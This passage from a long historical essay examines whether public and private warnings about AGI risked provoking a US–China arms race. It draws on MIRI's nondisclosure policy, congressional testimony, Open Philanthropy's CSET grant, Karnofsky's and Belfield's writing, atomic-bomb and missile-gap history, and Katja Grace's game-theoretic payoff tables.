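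Soares also said that researchers, himself included, had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. He said they thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared. He doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's current work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the ideas into equations.

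Elsewhere in the announcement, Soares explained that MIRI was not doing outreach because most people worried about AGI were already doing it in some form, while few were working directly on the central technical problems. He thought well-aimed outreach could be very valuable. Someone who thought publicity was likely to start an arms race would not normally be content to leave it to others.

Outsiders also treated the policy as a question about scientific publishing. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who thought the experiment was useful because other researchers would see its effects. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. As in 2013, MIRI worried about anyone who might use its results, not governments in particular.

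### Warnings in public

In July 2017, while Flynn was advising people to wait, Musk, the best-known person in the debate, told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. He said governments should regulate it before a disaster instead of afterward. Governors do not decide whether the United States enters an arms race, but the speech made headlines, and officials at the Pentagon could watch it too.

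OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, was also talking to Congress. Greg Brockman, another founder, appeared before a Senate subcommittee in late 2016. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he welcomed the hearing as an important first opportunity for senators to analyze what AI might do to the country and the world. In June 2018 two House subcommittees held a hearing partly to learn how AGI differs from existing AI and what it might make possible. Brockman told them in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity, and he defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

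In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), Clark told another House subcommittee that the risks were large enough to deserve "government attention, forecasting, and mitigation". He wanted Congress to fund more doctoral students in AI and assign one agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to measure AI progress. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technology until 1995. He argued that if more people in government followed AI closely, more of them would notice how fast it was moving and could make sensible policy.

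Clark presented all this as a way to keep the United States ahead. He said success in these areas would let the country lead AI development and so coordinate the world's response. He had commented on a draft of Brundage's guide, which warned about promoting strategic advantage, and his testimony shows how hard that warning was to follow. A witness who wants Congress to listen has good reason to mention American leadership. Clark also mentioned cooperation, and he attached OpenAI's charter, in which the company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. But an official in Beijing who read the testimony might have paid more attention to the part about leadership.

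Researchers also responded to official inquiries. Besides MIRI's comments to the White House, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop. Answering a request is a smaller step than approaching officials uninvited, because it does not draw their attention to a subject they had overlooked. Still, someone who strongly believed that talk of AGI would start a race could have declined.

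Officials reacted quite calmly to all this. Duettmann and colleagues note that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, had found in 2017 that it was too early to say what the government should do about AGI. When the Trump administration announced a new committee on AI, it said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". It also rejected international commitments based on fear of worst-case scenarios. This is roughly how Yudkowsky had expected politicians to respond. It counts against both sides of the argument about silence, because the warnings had neither started a crash program nor made the administration more interested in treaties.

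### A private pitch about China

Officials may have heard a more provocative message in private. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), the magazine reported that Altman met American intelligence officials in 2017 and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things," and promised proof that he never supplied.

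The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them later called it a sales pitch. This account is based on a recollection that became public about nine years after the meetings, so some details may be inaccurate.

Other evidence from the time makes the Chinese project doubtful. In 2017 the researcher Seth Baum tried to list every project in the world that was trying to build AGI, and found 45. According to a summary by Duettmann and colleagues, more than half were in the United States, and the few in China and Russia all had strong ties to Western organizations or to the international academic community. Only a handful had military connections, all of them American academic projects with military funding. Baum's survey would not have found a secret program, but the intelligence agencies had other ways to look for one.

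If the report is accurate, the meetings were close to a direct test of the claim that talk of AGI would start a government arms race. Officials heard a very alarming message, that AGI would be enormously important and that their main rival was already building it. They asked for evidence and were unimpressed, and no American crash program followed. Talk alone was not enough in 2017, though a better-documented claim might have worked, as might the same claim a few years later, once AI systems were more impressive.

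The magazine also described discussions inside OpenAI, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* repeats its account. In that account, Page Hedley, a policy adviser, presented ways to avoid an arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead make money by getting world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against one another. Clark recalled the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because not doing so would be dangerous. OpenAI calls this description ridiculous and says nobody took such a plan seriously, but former employees dispute that.

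These stories weaken the case for restraint by researchers, even if only the account of Altman's meetings is true. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone means well. Someone who needs billions of dollars has another motive to speak, and is likely to stress the rival more than the danger. Silence from a dozen people at Oxford could not have prevented that conversation and would only have kept the officials from hearing another version.

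### A workshop on the great powers

In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, held a meeting where about fifty people discussed how the great powers might coordinate on AGI. The participant list included Shulman, Armstrong and staff from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and 80,000 Hours, but no government representatives. Foresight had asked participants what the meeting should be about, and 72 percent of those who answered chose coordination, especially between the great powers.

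Duettmann and colleagues published the resulting report online for anyone to read and copy. They argued that an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race, partly because AI work is hard to monitor, as Shulman and Armstrong had said in 2011. The prospect of profit also gives private companies a reason to pursue AGI. And if a country's rivals merely suspected that it was close to AGI, they could have reason to do almost anything to stop it.

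A defense ministry would find this at least as interesting as anything in the private documents, so the report is strong evidence against a general taboo. The report does contain some of the milder norms. Duettmann and colleagues thought avoiding adversarial language might help, and suggested presenting AGI as a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But they doubted that better wording could outweigh the strong incentives to compete. They also hoped regular meetings would build trust and shared norms among safety organizations, so that none would do something the others considered harmful.

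The norm against race language was weak. GoodAI, a Czech company whose staff helped write the report, was running a public competition called "Solving the AI Race", which paid people around the world to think about the subject.

Duettmann and colleagues favored telling officials more. One of their recommendations was to close information gaps between the people who create technology and the people who regulate it, such as those between the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington.

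### Fifty-five million dollars for Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that would advise the government full time on AI and national security. Jason Matheny, the former FHI researcher who had directed IARPA, was to lead it. Muehlhauser, who had asked at MIRI in 2013 whether the world's elites would handle AI well, investigated the grant and announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

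Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected the government to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the results could depend on how well informed policymakers were. It also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, that national security officials were often too focused on having better technology than their rivals. Superior technology does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part of it. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy thought that arms races, and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons, might be emergent effects of AI.

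Open Philanthropy believed that officials were already inclined to race, and that the remedy was to give them better information about the danger. The claim that talk of AGI would start a race leads to the opposite advice. Dewey had said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was in frequent contact with government groups, but CSET was a much larger commitment. Its founding staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control, and Helen Toner, who had studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

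Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could bring "premature regulatory attention" by pointing out the connection between AI and security. It trusted Matheny's team to communicate carefully. Karnofsky had given much the same reason for caution in 2016. "Heavy government involvement" could include a military program, but Open Philanthropy singled out only regulation.

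The grant carried a more obvious risk of encouraging a race. One of CSET's main tasks was to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, in practice mainly China. Careful analysts could find that a rival was catching up, a possibility that Open Philanthropy's list of reservations about the grant does not mention. They could also calm officials by showing that a rival was weaker than feared, as American intelligence apparently did with the supposed Chinese AGI project. Open Philanthropy later increased its support, and CSET puts its total funding from 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

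## 2021–2022: The fear restated and disputed

Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals. Karnofsky, who still helped run Open Philanthropy, expected many other people to think about AI the same way. In 2021 he wrote a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. He forecast more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50 percent chance by 2060.

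Near the end of the series, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too carelessly, so people might work on trust between the major powers or discourage governments from "shoveling money into AI research". In the competition frame, it matters most which country or company builds it first, so people might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries or help a laboratory move faster if they trust its leaders.

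The two frames can lead to the same recommendation. A cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it can slow down later with a safe lead, much as James Miller had hoped in 2008. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and was unsure which mattered more. The answer depended largely on how hard it would be to give AI the right goals, and people who had studied this disagreed widely. In an informal survey sent to about 117 of them, some put the chance that such problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent and others above 95 percent.

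He feared that people would adopt the competition frame by default. In his view, people get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone, and they tend to be overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up AI is also lucrative. And people are more easily scared of falling behind a hostile country than of a machine with the wrong goals, which sounds like science fiction.

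Karnofsky listed spreading ideas among the few things that clearly helped, although his beliefs might have been a reason to say as little as possible about AI. He particularly wanted more people in AI laboratories and governments who took the danger seriously and cared about the whole world more than about their own country's lead. In the last essay of the series, *Call to Vigilance*, he asked readers not to rush into action, but suggested they learn about policy and national security.

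### Power is easier to explain than danger

Karnofsky described how a warning could backfire in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published in January 2023. In his scenario, someone who wants a friend to worry about AI risk starts by explaining that AI could be very powerful, because the friend won't care about the danger without believing that first. But the power of AI is easier to understand than the danger, and the friend tries to make sure that the right people or countries build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give examples.

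Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security. He thought their culture was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries, so they would respond, "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". In other words, he feared that talk of AGI would start an arms race. He also explained how an honest warning about both the power and the danger of AI could leave officials believing only in the power. Nobody can check his evidence, however, because he did not say who the people were or whether any worked for a government.

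He was nervous about this effect, and in a footnote he listed the precautions he had taken with his 2021 series. He chose the phrase "most important century" partly because a period that long would be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He raised the danger of AI with its own goals before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive. He accepted invitations to discuss the series on podcasts but did not seek them out, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject in more depth.

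Karnofsky's account is among the most direct evidence that the fear changed what someone in the community did. He was describing his motives more than a year later, though, and may have remembered them as clearer than they were. The precautions affected only the wording, order and promotion of the essays, and he still published the whole argument on a public blog, where defense officials could read it.

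He admitted that it was tempting to give up on spreading messages. But he rejected the view that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI. Without those efforts, he thought, there might have been more time, but almost nobody would have been working on the risks. He advised explaining in detail how AI could harm whoever built it, rather than telling people only that it would be powerful and would arrive soon.

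### Szilárd's secrets and his letter

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used the history of the atomic bomb to argue that people who warn of a race may themselves be wrong about it. The bomb could also serve as an example of a warning that started a weapons program. Belfield based the essay mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans.

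Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and for years tried to keep it quiet. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes Katja Grace's study of how well this worked. In 1934 he took out a secret patent. It is unclear whether he meant it to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. He had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended in 1939, when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. According to MIRI, this paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs.

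Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Joliot-Curie's team published the measurement on April 22, 1939. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterward. Szilárd's task was probably hopeless by then, because the chain reaction was easy to think of once fission was known. Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer had independently thought of it within about a week of one another.

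Joliot-Curie published a measurement that made a bomb look possible. He was not warning anyone, and governments drew their own conclusions from the result. The episode therefore supports MIRI's secrecy about technical results better than it supports keeping quiet about what AGI could do.

In August 1939 Szilárd went to the government himself, with the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed. He and many of the physicists who later built the bomb believed they were racing Hitler. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and nobody could rule out that Germany would stay ahead.

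Belfield treats the letter as a call for what became the Manhattan Project, but its direct effect was small. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. MIRI says the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American program. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb before late 1942 and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

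The push for Washington to act came from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in exile from the Nazis, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium. In a secret memorandum, they told the British government that Germany might get such a weapon, and that the best protection was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Britain started a program, which sent a detailed report to Washington. The head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then got Washington to act.

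Frisch and Peierls are a better example for the ignition claim than Szilárd, since their warning led fairly directly to a state program. But they could also show with a calculation that the weapon was feasible. Ord considers feasibility one of the most important secrets of the period, because governments were reluctant to spend so much on something that might not work. People who warned about AGI had no comparable calculation, so officials had more reason to wait.

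### A rival that was not racing

In June 1942, the German government decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Its scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that the nuclear reaction would stop once it had started. Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project therefore never had to deter Hitler from using a nuclear weapon, and that it mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade.

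He speculated that if nobody had built a bomb until the mid-1950s, the great powers might have had a much better chance of agreeing to limit it. Early plans for international control had failed partly because of Stalin's distrust, and Stalin died in March 1953.

Ord was less willing to call the German threat an illusion. He thought it was serious even in hindsight, because Germany had committed to the work earlier than the United States and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. But Germany had too few exceptional scientists, as the Nazis had driven many abroad. He also noted that signs of the American program slightly accelerated the German one.

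The atomic case partly supports the fear, since scientists who warned their governments did help start state programs. But it weakens the usual version, in which a warning makes two governments race each other. Germany had its own project before Einstein signed the letter, and it dropped the idea of a crash program while the American one was just starting. The Americans hurried mostly because of what they thought Germany might do.

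The Soviet Union, which did end up in an arms race, learned about the bomb in other ways. In 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on one because prominent physicists had begun to disappear from the journals. Spies later supplied thousands of pages of detail, and the Soviet government expanded its program again immediately after Hiroshima. If AI follows this pattern, a sudden silence among experts could itself alert a rival. Belfield suggested that governments watch for AI researchers who "go dark" and stop publishing.

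The Americans did not stop either when they learned that there was no German bomb program to deter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard this from a British colleague in late 1944 and became the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project because of it. Officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling the others why he had left. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that many of Rotblat's colleagues had access to the same information by then, and that people who have put years into a project seldom give it up.

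### The missile gap

Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy. In the late 1950s he joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, because he believed the United States was in another desperate race. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. That many might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to strike back. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the government of a "missile gap".

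According to a new intelligence estimate in June 1961, the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had never made the effort needed for a first-strike capability. Ellsberg wrote that this "virtually demolished" the premise of his work, that the Soviets, like Hitler, were bent on conquering the world.

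Belfield thought that the experts who believed in the missile gap had brought forward the stockpiling of these missiles by around five years and made the arms race more fearful and hasty. In October 1961, just after Khrushchev had made a conciliatory move over Berlin, an American official announced in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap. The Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and Belfield suggested that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

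RAND's analysts were misled by secret documents that the public could not criticize. Ellsberg blamed his security clearances for his mistake. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but their dissent was sidelined, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth persist. Similarly, an AI researcher who gets access to classified reports about China may become more confident about a race without becoming better informed.

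Belfield found the mood at RAND uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg's colleagues worked at all hours, talked about nothing else and felt that they were literally saving the world. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield had heard people who worked on AI risk say the same thing about pensions.

### Checking before sprinting

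Belfield worried about a future "AGI gap". People who had spent years warning about AI might decide that an unsafe rival had more than a 10 percent chance of building AGI first, and call for a crash program. It would perhaps cost $84 billion a year, the same share of the American economy that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. He thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If the Chinese project did not exist, the Americans would have brought AGI closer before anyone knew how to make it safe.

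This differs from the ignition claim. Karnofsky's friend hears a warning about AI and misses the point, whereas the people in Belfield's story understand the danger and race because of it, so careful wording would not stop them. Belfield wanted them to be highly confident that a rival was sprinting before they supported a sprint, and to be suspicious when told that the evidence was secret. He also reminded scientists that a crash program needs their support and labor, and that they can refuse to give either.

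He thought open research could help. CSET had shown that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced computer chips, and that over 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay. He believed these findings had dampened some of Washington's talk of a race. This is evidence that funding experts on Chinese technology, which might have encouraged a race, sometimes discouraged one.

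One reader objected that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. Nobody knew in 1939 what Germany would do, and if the worst fears had been right, Hitler would have been the only leader with a bomb. Belfield agreed that the decision to start was defensible at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sprinting adds 10 units of danger, that holding back adds 50 if the rival is sprinting, and that the chance of this is 30 percent. Holding back then adds 15 units on average, so the scientists should sprint. But if they could find out what the rival was doing, they would sprint only when it was, and the average would fall to 3. The Allies could well have been right to start but still wrong to spy so little on the German program, a failure that Ord found surprising.

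Another reader complained that Belfield had based his lessons on two cases that suited him. The United States had also expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build a bomb, and they took four years. Belfield mentioned that case in the essay but drew no lesson from it. He replied that he had not tried to establish which mistake is more common, only to remind people that this one can happen, and he hoped somebody would count the cases properly.

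### Reasons for not slowing AI down

By 2022 some people in the community were asking why they had put so little effort into slowing AI down. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many of them read, took up the question that August in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine a friendly "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was similar because two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing the most to advance the technology.

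One alternative was for people who worried about AI to behave more like environmentalists. They could be a little colder toward friends who took jobs advancing AI, or press for regulation. They might trust the government to regulate wisely, or at least expect its rules to be burdensome enough to slow the industry.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarized Alexander's reasons against slowing down AI. Restraint would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so somebody more reckless would build AGI first. A worldwide agreement could prevent that, but some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Campaigning against AI companies would also offend people whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously inside those companies.

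In this argument, the race has already begun and the danger is losing it, whereas Tomasik's friend feared in 2013 that talking about a race would start one. Either belief could stop someone from asking a government for restraint, so by 2022 a reluctance to lobby was even weaker evidence than before for the claim that such talk would start a race.

Alexander later argued that the United States would not lose its lead by adopting safety rules. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimated that such rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model, while the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. This answers the worry about modest rules but not about a long pause.

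Grace had spent months asking people why they did not try to slow AI down. Besides Alexander's reasons, they told her that:

- any delay would be too short to matter
- nobody could convince enough people of the danger
- safety research goes better when AI is more advanced
- regulators knew too little to write good rules

She suspected other motives too, such as the hope of living long enough to enjoy what AI might bring. Her long list does not include the fear that warning governments would make them race. People may have had that fear without mentioning it, because she was asking about slowing AI down, not about briefing officials. But one method she proposed was telling the world that AI was becoming seriously dangerous, and anyone who thought such a warning would start an arms race had an obvious reason to object.

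She did agree with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic of slowing AI. She thought the taboo came partly from a fear of seeming uncooperative, and partly from people picturing sabotage or terrorism rather than laboratories agreeing on when to pause.

### The payoffs of a race

Grace's main reply to the argument about losing a race was that AI might not be an arms race. She began with a simple arms race between two players who each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

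She then supposed that building might destroy everything both players own. If neither builds, both get 0. Otherwise, one player's average result depends on how likely the disaster is:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

When disaster is certain, building is always a mistake. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, a player should build if the rival builds and hold back if the rival holds back. With these payoffs, the same is true of any chance between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, the game is an ordinary arms race. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of some research.

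An official who has never thought about AGI has no reason to fund it. If a warning convinces him only that AGI would be powerful, he is in the top row of the table and will build it whether or not the rival does. If the warning also convinces him that disaster is as likely as not, he will build it only if he expects the rival to. The ignition claim assumes that officials end up in the top row, like Karnofsky's friend.

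Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman later argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. States that understood the risks would prefer that everyone hold back, but each would have to trust the others to do so. Grace's middle row has this structure, and it requires a great deal of trust. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, a player should hold back only if the rival is less than 20 percent likely to build. At an 80 percent chance, holding back is better unless the rival is more than about 88 percent likely to build. In this game, convincing both governments of the danger greatly reduces how much they need to trust each other.

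But governments would have to rate the danger as very high. An official who thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster is still in an ordinary arms race, even though most people would find that risk appalling. The cadets Chalmers met at West Point had heard about the danger and still did not want their country to stop. The trust dilemma is a good reason to tell governments more about the danger, but it does not show that they would rate it high enough to stop.

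Grace's friends also objected that even if a race would probably kill everyone, the winner might control the whole future if people survived, so it was worth trying to make sure that the winner had good values. She answered with a more detailed model, in which one side's safety research also helps the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival gets half the benefit of any safety work. The best choice is still to work entirely on safety and let the rival win, because a rival's victory with half the benefit of that work is better than one's own victory with none. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues has no such sharing, which is one reason racing looks harder to avoid there. Grace's result depends on the rival using the research, and she claimed only that the answer was less obvious than people assumed.

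She also thought people underestimated how often the world holds back from developing a technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have all left human cloning mostly alone without a treaty. She argued that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

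### What readers made of the politics

Some people who discussed Grace's essay online thought she was too optimistic about governments. One wrote that policymakers and most AI experts saw the risks as speculative, saw large benefits in rapid progress, and feared foreign rivals more than she had assumed in her payoffs. The same commenter noted that Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Congress's commission on AI, was among those publicly arguing that bad humans were a greater danger than an AI revolt. People who believe that remain in the top row of the table, however often they hear about the danger.

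The same participant recalled that near the end of the Obama administration, the president had asked his scientific advisers what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The conclusion was to pay no attention to it, because it was not an immediate threat. The participant gave no source, but the story fits the White House report of 2016. If it is accurate, the warning had reached the president. The participant concluded that safety advocates needed stronger evidence of the danger, and that governments might then spend tens of billions of dollars on safety.

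Another reader thought Grace's games left out how AI advances. In this reader's view, developers decide whether to build a machine that is 1 percent better than the last, which usually goes well, rather than whether to build one that might kill everyone. Since no one knows which step will be fatal, one laboratory that still thinks the next step is safe can take it after all the others have stopped. This objection is hard to answer with information alone, because governments could agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still disagree about how close it was.

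Participants also disagreed about whether the community had discouraged people from approaching outsiders. One who had left MIRI for academia around 2017 said that ordinary people understood the risk easily, but that on LessWrong it had felt "fraught to even suggest" that outsiders might recognize it and be worth coordinating with. Others strongly disagreed. One called the idea "completely uncontroversial accepted wisdom" and said the whole field of AI governance rested on it. Both may have been describing their own circles accurately. Neither side attributed any reluctance to a fear of starting an arms race. One person doubted the value of coordination because they did not expect the world to react sanely.

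By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing the subject openly. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November. These discussions don't show why the governments became interested. By then AI had become far more capable, companies had spent years telling Washington about a race with China, and each government had been watching the other, so officials would have had plenty of reasons to pay attention even if nobody had warned them about AGI.
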